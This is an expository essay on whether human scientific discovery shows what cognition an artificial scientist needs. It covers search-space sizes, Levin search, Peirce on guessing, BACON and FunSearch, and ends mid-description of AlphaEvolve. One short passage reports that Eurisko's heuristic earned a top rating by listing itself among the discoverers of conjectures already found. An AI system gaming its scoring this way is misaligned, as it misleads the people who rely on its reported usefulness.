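# Whether human scientific discovery shows what cognition an artificial scientist needs

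## What is inferred from human scientists, and how to test it

An artificial scientist is a computer system that does some or all of the work of research, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing and running experiments, and revising its conclusions in light of the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls Adam the first. Adam was a laboratory robot from King's own project that tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s. Far more general systems have followed. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a single unreleased model, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026). Results without a machine-checked proof may still contain errors.

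Nobody knows how much of a human scientist's mind an artificial scientist needs. Most arguments about this start from history, because until recently humans had made every scientific discovery on record. Some people argue that an artificial scientist must, for example, follow hunches or quarrel with colleagues, because human scientists made discoveries that way. Others argue that it can do without a particular ability because human scientists did.

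Designers of AI research systems tend to argue from how human scientists have worked. *MirrorMind* (2025), a proposal for giving such systems the memories of individual scientists, says existing systems suffer from "cognitive flatness", meaning that they go through the steps of research without a person's past experience, habits of method or long-running interests. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wants machines that doubt what everyone else accepts, as great scientists do, more than machines that resemble a student who knows every answer. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, hold that recreating the traits of the best researchers is essential to science by machines, even if some of them turn out to be impossible to copy.

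Duede and Friedman argue the opposite in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. Several philosophers deny that AI systems can discover anything because, they say, these systems lack competence in a discipline, awareness of the limits of that competence, or broad knowledge of a field. Duede and Friedman's counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, noticed odd "scruff" on a radio telescope's chart recorder. She could not explain it or tell whether it conflicted with astrophysical theory. She kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish, and he and others worked out that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar. If she discovered the pulsar without deep competence, then discovery does not require it.

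A single discovery made without a trait refutes the claim that every discovery needs it. But Jocelyn Bell Burnell's discovery of pulsars is weak evidence that expertise is unnecessary. As a doctoral student in radio astronomy, she already knew something about the field, and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had the expertise she lacked. A machine with no such supervisor to consult might need more expertise than she did.

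### Four terms

Much depends on what counts as a *discovery*. Duede and Friedman define it as revealing or bridging an epistemic gap, a gap in what people know. Bell Burnell revealed one, because nothing in the astronomy of 1967 accounted for her signal. The team that in 2004 dug up *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals, bridged a gap that biologists already knew about. The definition doesn't mention minds, which makes it convenient for comparing humans with machines, but philosophers who think discovery includes understanding what one has found will object that it settles the dispute by stipulation. Duede and Friedman's use of the definition also still involves some cognition. They deny that the farmers who struck the first fragments of China's Terracotta Army in 1974 discovered it, and Bell Burnell differs from the farmers in that she noticed a departure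 from the pattern and followed it up.

A *hypothesis space* is the set of all candidate answers that someone could state for a problem. If the problem is how to pack parcels into vans, the space contains every rule anyone could write down for choosing the next van. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that directs a search towards promising candidates without guaranteeing success, such as putting each parcel in the van where it will leave the least spare room.

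The last distinction is between *function* and *process*. A trait's function is what it contributes to discovery, and its process is how humans carry it out. Curiosity's function is to steer exploration towards places where there is something to learn, and in humans the process is a feeling. Krenn and Champion describe programs that earned rewards for actions whose consequences they predicted badly. The programs learned to play many computer games without using the score. A machine may therefore need the function of curiosity without needing the feeling.

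### Griffiths's three limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) derives many human traits from limits on time, computation and communication.

People have limited time to learn, both in a given situation and over a lifetime. People who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived, and even a whole life spent learning is less than a million hours. Lifespan also determines how long it is worth exploring before using what one knows. With so little time, people have to learn from little data, which requires a strong inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Machines can have far more data. The language model GPT-3 was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths converts into more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

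Griffiths treats evolution as an earlier round of training on a much larger body of data, with its results already in place at birth. On this account, children may learn from far less data than machines do because of that earlier training, so their example doesn't show that a machine without it could learn from as little.

Computation is limited because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so people split problems into parts and reuse old solutions (Griffiths puts the habit of forming subgoals down to the same cause). His example is the Rubik's cube. No scrambled cube is more than 20 moves from solution, but the shortest routes have little structure, and he describes them as entries in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. To say when such shortcuts are worth taking, he uses a formula from the theory of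 rational meta-reasoning, which treats thinking as something with a price. A reasoner should choose the computation *c* that maximizes

max over *a* of E[*u*(*x*)] − cost(*c*),

where *a* is an action, *x* its outcome and *u*(*x*) the value of that outcome. E is the average over outcomes, weighted by the probabilities that the computation yields. When thinking costs almost nothing, it pays to think for longer. As the cost rises, a rough method that usually works becomes the better choice, errors included.

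Human communication is limited because no one can copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths traces teaching, language and the scientific journal to this limit. Engineers, however, can copy what one machine has learned directly into another.

He concludes that machines need human traits if they face human constraints. Some machines do face them. Data can be scarce for everyone in particle physics and cosmology, and a space probe with little power and a slow radio link would face all three limits.

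This is an argument from design that no experiment has tested. It shows that a limit would make a trait useful, but the trait may also be useful for other reasons. Machines also escape these limits only partly. As DeBardeleben points out, every call to a model and every simulation costs money, so even a system with enormous resources has to choose what to compute next, and cost(*c*) never reaches zero. Other limits, such as an accelerator's finite hours of beam time, have nothing to do with brains, and no amount of reasoning can replace a measurement that nobody has made. A habit that reduces the number of experiments needed could therefore look like a workaround for human limits and still be something that any scientist needs.

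### Three tests

Three questions help to separate what humans need from what any discoverer needs:

1. Does the trait make up for a human limit?
2. Has a machine made a comparable discovery without it?
3. Does the problem itself demand the trait's function of any discoverer?

The claim that any system able to make a certain kind of discovery must have a given trait might be called a necessity claim. Bin packing, which Duede and Friedman discuss at length, shows that the need for a trait can come from the solver's limits or from the problem itself. The task is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. When the solver knows all the sizes beforehand, an exhaustive search would in principle find the best packing, and a rule of thumb makes up for a lack of computing power. Machines share this lack, since the search takes too long for large collections. When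 the items arrive one at a time, the best packing depends on items that nobody has seen yet, so every solver, however fast, has to rely on a rule that might turn out badly.

A machine has also made a discovery in bin packing. The system, FunSearch, paired a language model that wrote candidate packing rules with a program that scored them. After roughly a million rounds, it produced a new rule that packs items tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. The model had no special training on mathematical texts, and nothing in the system reflected on its own competence. Duede and Friedman consider this a discovery made without any of the abilities that philosophers had called necessary.

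This case does count against the claim that a discoverer must know its field. But human researchers picked the problem, wrote the frame the rules had to fit into, and built the scorer, so they supplied the knowledge of what would make one rule better than another. King asks evaluators to record who chose the problem, who supplied the key hypothesis and who repaired the failures. Without such a record, a machine can seem to have succeeded without a trait that the people working with it supplied.

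The answers also differ in how much they prove. A clear case of a machine making a discovery without a trait shows that the trait is not necessary for that kind of discovery, but the lack of such a case proves little while machines keep improving. Tracing a trait to a human limit only gives a reason to doubt that a machine needs it, because the trait may also serve other purposes. Duede and Friedman give the example of a scientist's ability to explain why a finding matters. Even if the finding did not depend on that ability, the ability helps colleagues decide where to put their effort. Only an argument from the problem itself can establish that every discoverer needs something, and it establishes only what function is needed, not how a machine should carry it out.

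### Two weaknesses in the evidence

The historical record covers only one kind of mind. King argues that the scientific method arose only once, in seventeenth-century Europe (some historians would dispute this), and that today's scientists pass through much the same textbooks, disciplines and journals. If King is right, the record may be even narrower. It also includes only the discoveries that human minds could make. Suppose some discoveries require holding a million details in mind at once but don't require a simple guiding idea. Humans would have made none of them, and a historian would find a simple guiding idea behind every recorded discovery.

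Krenn worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on an AI system for designing gravitational wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers had been refining for twenty to thirty years. The system found more than a dozen designs that are, in theory, more sensitive. Krenn and Champion report that after half a year of analysis, the team could check the calculations but could not say why the designs worked. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) notes that philosophers of science could once treat discovery and understanding as a single practice, because human discovery depended on understanding. If the detectors perform as calculated, an artificial scientist's discoveries need not depend on understanding in the same way.

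Language models are a poor second sample because they learn from human writing. As King says, they absorb human assumptions, fashions and omissions along with human knowledge. Training them to predict existing text also rewards conformity with it. A model may reason by analogy because its training text is full of people doing so, which means its use of analogy is not evidence that discovery requires it. If a model solves a problem without some human trait, that does not show the trait is unnecessary, because people who had it may already have done the part of the work that needed it, in the papers the model learned from. Using more models does not help, since, as DeBardeleben notes, agreement among models that share training data and ways of failing cannot establish that an idea is sound.

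Tests based on rediscovery are the most vulnerable to contamination, since the answer may be in the training data. Wolf suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know about yet, but concedes that this is hard when most models have trained on virtually everything humans have written. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is in an earlier year, such as 1910, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect.

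Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, the developers of one such model, Talkie, repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with knowledge only up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. So far these models are small. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, and the largest is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Developers also have to take care to exclude later information. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI systems to transcribe scanned pages, because those systems can add present-day facts to old documents. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of another model, GPT-1900, includes some text from after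 1900, and its developers had to train a separate version without it.

The card for a further version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes training the model to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails on observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It scored 0.58 on the developers' physics evaluation, and a later version did better. Even a perfect score would overstate the model's ability to make discoveries, because the developers knew which observations had mattered, and picking those out of everything that puzzled physicists in 1900 was a good part of the original achievement. Training on old text can keep the answers out, but a successful model would still have learned how to do research from the human scientists of the period.

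Programs that learn mainly from a game or a physical simulation are less influenced by human writing than language models are. The curiosity-driven game-playing programs and the detector designs are therefore better evidence on this point than anything a language model does, although people still chose the goal in each case.

### Restating the traits

Krenn and Champion want to rewrite the traits of good researchers in terms that apply equally to people and machines, and that a computer can measure. Their list includes understanding, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty. Surprise shows what a rewriting involves. One existing measure, Shannon's surprisal, is −log *p*(*x*), which grows as an observation *x* becomes less probable under the current model. Another, Bayesian surprise, measures how far the observation shifts belief across the hypotheses *h*:

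Σ *p*(*h*|*x*) log [*p*(*h*|*x*) / *p*(*h*)].

A page of random digits has very high surprisal, because any particular page is extremely improbable, but its Bayesian surprise is zero for a reader who already believed the digits were random. Bayesian surprise is the more useful measure for a scientist, and neither measure is defined in terms of a feeling.

The approach has had at least one practical success. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. With that in mind, Krenn and his colleagues built Theseus, an algorithm that designs quantum-optics experiments as simplified graphs. The researchers immediately saw the structure underlying one of its solutions, a way of producing entangled particles, and extended it to more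 complex cases. Earlier machine designs had usually taken weeks to understand.

Other traits have been harder to formalize. Krenn's group had more than a hundred research leaders rate over four thousand AI-generated ideas for interest, and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Krenn and Champion also admit that the two formulas for surprise miss the emotion that psychologists describe, and they ask whether a machine would need it. That is the right question to ask of each trait, but it is hard to reconcile with their conviction that recreating the traits is essential. Once curiosity is defined as a reward for bad predictions, the case for including it depends on how the reward affects discovery, and the fact that human scientists are curious adds little support.

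Their list still comes from human scientists. They wonder whether machines might explore more eagerly if given an artificial version of mortality, since awareness of a finite life drives some researchers. Griffiths describes a short life as one of the limits that human traits exist to overcome, so a designer would need a strong reason to build it in. The list also omits any ability that would help a discoverer but that no human has ever had.

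## How many hypotheses there are, and why blind search fails

Any scientist, human or not, has to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. If there are only a few candidates, the scientist can test them all and needs no skill at choosing between them. How well this method works depends on how many hypotheses there are, how many of them are good enough, and how many the scientist can test.

### Proteins, drugs and formulas

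A protein is a chain of amino acids, and living things build almost all their proteins from the same 20 kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids therefore has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. Nobody could make more than a tiny fraction of them. According to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*, a collection of such proteins with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10^47 different sequences.

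Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, call the figure of 10^130 a straw man. Most amino acids in a protein can change without much effect on its structure, so many sequences amount to the same protein. If all that matters is whether each amino acid attracts or repels water, the count drops to 2^100, or about 10^30. If, in addition, only the amino acids on the surface matter, it drops to 2^33, which is under ten billion. Dryden and colleagues estimate that life has tried between 4 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^43 sequences, and conclude that evolution may have explored every protein worth having. Sorting amino acids into only two types is an extreme assumption, since many enzymes stop working if one particular amino acid changes, but the number of sequences clearly overstates the number of different answers.

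The usual estimate of the number of possible drug-like molecules is 10^60. It comes from simple calculations that depend on how large a molecule may be. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* gives about 10^36 for molecules up to one common size limit and about 10^72 for molecules twice as heavy. *Molpher*, a paper on software for exploring these molecules, lists estimates from 10^23 to 10^100. Combining known chemical groups gives 10^20 to 10^24, and one extrapolation from the growth of chemical databases gives only 3.4 × 10^9. The low estimates mostly reflect what chemists know how to make, while the high ones include many molecules that nobody knows how to make.

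Formulas are easier to count. In symbolic regression, a program looks for a formula that fits data, and it represents each formula as a tree whose nodes are operators, variables and constants. A straight line, *a* + *bx*, has five nodes. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, counts *n*^*k* ways of filling *k* nodes from *n* symbols. Ten symbols give 100,000 ways to fill five nodes, ten billion ways to fill ten and 10^20 ways to fill twenty. Many of these are duplicates. If *a* can be any number, for example, *ax* and *x*/*a* describe the same lines. Removing duplicates shrinks the space by orders of magnitude, according to *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024), but the space still grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

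Desmond's program tries every formula up to a chosen size, measured in nodes. Reaching ten nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time, and he estimates that even a vastly bigger computer would add only about one more. Within that range, trying everything works very well. On a simple test problem with data generated from the bell curve, his program recovered the exact formula in its simplest form. Of five leading programs that search more selectively, four missed the formula and the fifth found a needlessly complicated version of it.

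Ten nodes may be enough for a good deal of physics. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), which uses the same method to study the early universe, notes that the expressions in a wide range of physical problems are typically short enough for this method to find. But those expressions may be short partly because humans found them and would have had trouble finding long ones.

### What computing power buys

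Suppose there are *N* hypotheses, *M* of them are acceptable, and a searcher can afford *T* tests. If it picks blindly, each test succeeds with probability *M*/*N*, so it can expect *T* × *M*/*N* successes. Once that number reaches one, the searcher has a good chance of finding an answer without any help. If the number falls short of one, something has to improve the odds of each test by a factor of *N*/(*M* × *T*). A bit of information is worth a factor of two, so the guidance must supply about

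log2(*N* / (*M* × *T*)) bits.

A hint provides one bit if it correctly eliminates half the candidates. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, use a similar quantity, −log2(*M*/*N*), to measure the information needed to specify something that performs a given function. Unlike theirs, the formula above subtracts the information that testing can provide.

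A computer can realistically run a billion tests. In drug discovery, for example, programs can now estimate how well several billion compounds would fit a target protein, according to *Virtual fragment screening for DNA repair inhibitors in vast chemical space*. The table compares 10^9 tests with 10^18 tests for 10^60 hypotheses.

| Acceptable answers (*M*) | Bits still needed after 10^9 tests | Bits still needed after 10^18 tests |
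|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 140 |
| 10^20 | 103 | 73 |
| 10^40 | 37 | 7 |
| 10^51 | 0 | 0 |

With a single acceptable answer, the extra computing power saves about 30 of the 169 bits. A computer that had run a billion tests every second since the universe began, roughly 10^17 seconds ago, would still need about 113 bits. The size of the space also matters. If there were only 3.4 × 10^9 drug-like molecules, a billion tests would leave less than two bits to find.

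The bottom row of the table is more realistic than it may look. In *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025) put about 100 million random genes into the bacterium *E. coli* and exposed the bacteria to a virus that kills them. A gene of the length they used has about 10^90 possible sequences, so they sampled only a tiny fraction of the space. They still found 358 genes that protected the bacteria, or roughly one in 280,000. Picking out one such gene therefore took only about 18 bits, and 100 million tests can supply more than 26 bits.

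These genes worked because there are many ways to keep a virus out. Some prompted the bacteria to coat themselves in slime, and others reduced the surface protein that the virus attaches to. A second library of the same size, with more of the amino acids that repel water, yielded 4,516 protective genes. The researchers supplied nearly four bits of guidance by biasing the library this way. RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions are rarer, at about one in 10^12 or 10^13 random sequences for some kinds, according to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*. Experimenters still find them, because a single test tube can hold 10^15 sequences.

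*M* also depends on how good an answer has to be. For example, far more genes give a bacterium some protection than give it complete protection. For most problems nobody knows *M*, and Wong and colleagues concede that calculating their measure requires knowing how every possible configuration would perform. The formula therefore rarely gives a usable number for a real scientific problem, but it does show that a search needs guidance when there are many candidates and very few answers.

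The calculation also assumes that we learn nothing from a failed test about the candidates still to be tried. A lock with 60 dials of ten digits each has 10^60 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock has opened has no realistic chance of opening it. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can follow the clicks and open the lock in at most 600 tries, without any special insight.

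Nature sometimes makes partial progress detectable. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued that natural selection could work only if functional proteins were a small change away from other functional proteins, and *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* explains that engineers rely on this when they start from a weakly active protein and improve it by small changes. Experimenters can also make partial progress detectable by holding every variable but one constant. *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming* (2023) proves that for certain formulas with *m* variables, a search from simple formulas to complex ones must cover a space that grows exponentially with *m*. Controlling the variables splits that search into a series of small ones whose number grows only in proportion to *m*.

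### Levin's universal search

In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose answers are easy to check, without knowing anything else about it. Someone who can't decide between two methods can run both at once, giving each half the time, and this takes at most twice as long as the faster method would have taken alone. Levin's search extends this idea to every possible computer program.

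There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all get equal time. Instead, a program *p* that is *l*(*p*) bits long gets a 2^−*l*(*p*) share, so a three-bit program gets 1/8 of the time and a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one. In practice, a computer runs the programs in turn, shortest first, with a small time limit. It checks whatever they produce, then doubles the limit and starts again.

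If a program of length *l* would solve the problem in *t* steps, the whole search takes at most about 2^(*l*+1) × *t* steps, according to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). For a ten-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the limit is about two million steps, which a modern computer can run in a fraction of a second. But each extra bit doubles the limit. If the shortest program that solves the problem is a hundred bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and also needs 1,000 steps, the search could take 2.5 × 10^33 steps. At a billion billion steps per second, that would take 80 million years.

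Given enough time, universal search would solve any problem that some program can solve and whose answers can be checked quickly, and it would do so without hunches or colleagues. For these problems, the claim that some human trait is strictly necessary for discovery can hold only if it is about discovery within some limit on time and computing power.

The search is partly guided, though, since it favours short programs. *The New AI* describes a more general version in which the designer can give each program any starting probability *P*(*p*), and the delay is proportional to 1/*P*(*p*). A designer who knew enough to give the right program a probability of one in a thousand would cut the search from 2.5 × 10^33 steps to a million or two, and the time from 80 million years to a tiny fraction of a second. *Algorithmic Information Theory* mentions a later method, due to Marcus Hutter, that adds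 an even larger constant to the running time instead of multiplying it by a huge factor.

Levin's search also depends on being able to check an answer quickly, as one can with a factorization. Some physical theories took decades to check, and a universal search would have had to check all the wrong ones in the same way.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that no search method can do well on every problem without assumptions about what the problem is like. Averaged over all possible problems, all search methods perform equally well. A method that moves towards better scores does no better on average than one that moves towards worse scores or one that picks at random.

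Suppose a forecaster has seen a blue sky for 1,000 days, and the sky can only be blue or green. Of all the possible histories that begin this way, exactly half continue with a green sky tomorrow. If every history is equally likely, those 1,000 days are no evidence about tomorrow's sky, and the forecaster will be right half the time whether she predicts blue or green. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses this example to show how strange it is to treat every history as equally likely.

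In a world drawn at random from all the possible ones, almost everything would look like noise. Researchers usually make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives the standard result that at most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of all strings can be shortened by *k* bits or more. At most about one string in a million, for example, can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Yet an astronomer can replace a century of planetary positions with a few equations and some starting values, which saves many thousands of bits, and strings drawn at random would almost never allow such a saving.

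The theorem is sound, but it averages over problems that hardly resemble the ones scientists face. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that anything is equally possible at any point "misguided". It also admits that assuming regularity instead is circular, because the reason for expecting the world to stay regular is that it has been regular so far. This is David Hume's problem of induction, and it applies to machines as much as to people. Refusing to assume any regularity is no safer, since a world without regularity would contain nothing to discover.

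The theorem does imply that guidance works only if it suits the problem, because any inductive bias that helps with some problems must hurt with others. A preference for smooth curves helps someone measuring how a kettle cools but hinders someone guessing a password. It is therefore fair to ask, as people did before computers existed, how human scientists came to have biases that suit the physical world.

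### Peirce on guessing

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that scientists found true theories much too quickly for luck to explain. In an essay in the posthumous collection *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), he supposes that there may be trillions of possible theories about molecules, that only one is true, and that the world's mathematical physicists would need about half a century to test each one. Trying them haphazardly would be hopeless. With a trillion theories and one true answer, the formula above gives 40 bits. A century of work, enough to test two theories, would account for one of those bits.

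Peirce went further in the draft *A Neglected Argument* (1908). There he says the odds against anyone having yet found the right explanation of a given fact by chance are greater than "a number written with fifty figures". That is about 165 bits, though he says the number means "utterly overwhelming", so he may not have calculated it. He infers that people have a power of divination, "primary or derived", which doesn't usually make the first guess right but keeps the number of wrong guesses small.

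Peirce traced this power to instinct. The human mind developed under the laws of nature, so he thought it natural that the mind should tend to think along the same lines. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, a text of his that appeared online in 2013, he describes physics and the study of minds as outgrowths of a guessing instinct that induction has corrected. An animal that had no feel for how things move, or for what other animals were about to do, would not live long. (Peirce called the forming of explanatory hypotheses abduction, and philosophers still dispute whether he meant coming up with them or deciding which to pursue.)

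He also changed his mind about which hypotheses the instinct favours. For years he had read Galileo's advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis as meaning the logically simplest, which is close to the preference built into Levin's search. By 1908 he thought logical simplicity mattered much less than whether a hypothesis felt natural to the human mind. If he was right, an artificial scientist that merely favoured short formulas would lack the guide that human scientists have used and would need a different one.

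At least three other explanations compete with instinct. One is that Peirce miscounted because he left out the failures. History books record the guesses that worked, along with a few famous mistakes such as caloric, the weightless fluid that was supposed to carry heat. Nobody wrote down the ideas that people dropped after ten minutes. A million forgotten guesses would account for 20 bits, half of what the trillion theories require. But even ten billion people guessing once a second for a century would account for only about 65 bits of the larger number, leaving 100 unexplained.

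Inherited theory explains more, because scientists rarely start from all the hypotheses that anyone could state. Desmond points out that physicists usually derive a law from theoretical principles and only then compare it with data. He gives Max Planck's formula for the light from a hot body as the most notable exception. Even Planck started from a formula, already published by Wilhelm Wien, that worked at short wavelengths. Planck's formula differs from Wien's essentially by a "−1" in the denominator. With ten available symbols and about a dozen places to insert a pair, there are only around a thousand ways to add two symbols to Wien's formula, so on this rough count the last step took about 10 bits of information.

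Planck also had new measurements at long wavelengths, which showed where Wien's formula failed. Evidence like this helps scientists form guesses as well as eliminate them. A person fitting a straight line to data, for example, calculates the slope from the points instead of trying slopes one at a time. Peirce's odds are for a scientist drawing from every possible explanation, but the facts have often ruled out most of them, or even indicated what form the answer should take.

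Somebody had to guess the inherited theories in the first place, but early scientists could have done so in small steps if they could check their progress along the way. Peirce claimed that the odds would be overwhelming even for the first facts that could give science a start, but he assumed that a whole theory had to be guessed in one go. Guessing in steps is more like opening the lock with the clicking dials. A 170-bit theory split into seventeen steps of 10 bits takes about a thousand tries per step, or about 17,000 in total. Science doesn't always divide up so neatly, but it has had thousands of years to accumulate small steps.

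Atoms are a good test of the instinct theory. Peirce expected instinct to serve people well in mechanics and in understanding one another, where their ancestors had needed it. In the essay about the trillions of theories, he saw very little reason to expect simple laws for atoms and doubted, correctly, that the laws of mechanics would hold for them. Yet within a few decades of his death in 1914, physicists had worked out quantum mechanics, which hardly anyone finds natural. Their extensive mathematics and many measurements of light from atoms seem to explain this success better than an instinct that evolved among falling rocks and other animals. Instinct may still have helped with the mathematics, which Peirce's phrase "primary or derived" allows for.

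Peirce was also wary of relying on hunches. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he calls it a grave mistake to give much weight to how likely a hypothesis seems before testing, except in extreme cases, because such judgements are mostly subjective.

His argument against chance is much stronger than his argument for instinct. Any discoverer searching a large space with few answers needs guidance, because no realistic number of tests can make up for the lack of it. This follows from the problem itself, so it applies to machines as much as to people. But the guidance could be an instinct, an inherited theory, a score that improves as the search gets closer, a programmer's rule of thumb, or patterns learned from data by a program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

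## Guided search, from programmed rules of thumb to thousands of agents

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who became one of the founders of AI research in the 1950s, thought that scientists make discoveries through ordinary problem solving. In his account, a scientist searches a space of possible hypotheses, using heuristics to decide which to try first and some method of getting from one to the next, just as people do when they solve chess problems. A great discovery may take a longer search or better heuristics, but Simon saw no need for a separate creative faculty, and he explained even intuition as the recognition of learned patterns.

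His first evidence came from mathematics. In 1956, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Among other methods, the program looked for a statement that would imply the theorem and then tried to prove that statement, repeating the step to build a chain. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, so the programmers added rules of thumb for dropping unpromising ones. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter, and one of its proofs was shorter than the book's.

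Unlike a theorem prover, which starts with the statement it has to prove, a scientist looking for a law of nature doesn't know what the law will say. So Simon's thesis also needed a program that could find laws in data.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon built such a program, BACON, with Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow. As King describes it, the program looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. Three rules are enough for Kepler's third law:

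- If a quantity has the same value in every row of the table, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, multiply them.

The table below shows these rules applied to modern figures for the six planets Johannes Kepler knew. *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's, and *P* is the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in years.

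| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program divides one by the other. The result, *D*/*P*, falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies again and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. (Jupiter's value is closer to 1.001, because Jupiter is heavy enough to move the Sun slightly. A program working on real figures has to accept values that are nearly constant.)

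Kepler began looking for a link between planets' distances and periods in the 1590s and published this one in 1619. The comparison overstates BACON's achievement, because its programmers had already chosen the two variables that mattered and left out everything else one could record about a planet, such as its brightness or colour. They also supplied clean numbers, including each planet's average distance, which astronomers had to work out from years of observations and a theory that put the Sun in the middle.

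Once the programmers had chosen the variables, there was little left to search. A program with no heuristics could try every formula that multiplies a power of *D* by a power of *P*, with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3. There are only 24, counting a formula and its reciprocal as one. BACON's rules find the law at the third formula, so they save at most a factor of eight, or three bits in the terms of the earlier calculation. If the table had instead listed ten properties of each planet, there would have been 45 pairs to choose from. Picking the right pair would then have saved more than five bits, so the programmers contributed more guidance than the program did.

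Yulin Qin and Simon later gave the same problem to people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), they describe tape-recording 14 students as they looked for a law relating two columns of numbers. The numbers were planetary distances and periods, but the students didn't know that. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. The recordings showed them trying one function after another, using rules of thumb much like BACON's.

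Qin and Simon concluded that people of ordinary academic ability can rediscover such a law without any special creative process. The experiment supports this for the last step of Kepler's work, but the students started with the same advantages as BACON, and they also knew there was a law to find. Simon could reply that choosing the variables is itself a search, in a larger space and with different heuristics, and he may be right, but neither BACON nor the students had to do it.

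### From written rules to language models

BACON's rules would work on any table of numbers, whereas DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in the 1960s, relied on chemists' knowledge. It worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. Rules about how molecules break helped it discard most candidate structures. According to King, DENDRAL reached expert level in its narrow field. Its successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples.

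Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from around 1980, searched for new heuristics as well as new concepts, and rated each heuristic by how useful it had been. Lenat reported that one new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible rating. It got this rating by looking for valuable conjectures that had already been found and adding itself to the list of their discoverers. Because a search improves whatever its score measures, Eurisko's imperfect measure of usefulness let a heuristic gain a high rating without being useful.

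In FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that found the bin-packing rule, a language model produced the candidates. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in *n* dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, that contain no three points on a line. The problem is to find the largest such set. FunSearch's constructions led to what DeBardeleben calls the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast these sets can grow with *n*.

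AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to a wider range of problems. One of them asks how to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length one so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The search goes as follows:

1. People write a starting program and an evaluator. The program has to output 78 numbers, a position and a radius for each circle. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap, which means that the distance between two centres is at least the sum of the two radii. The score is the sum of all 26 radii.
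2. The system picks a few earlier programs and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A language model, the proposer, writes a changed version of the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the output. Anything that crashes or breaks a rule gets no score.
5. The system stores the programs worth keeping, and the search returns to the second step.

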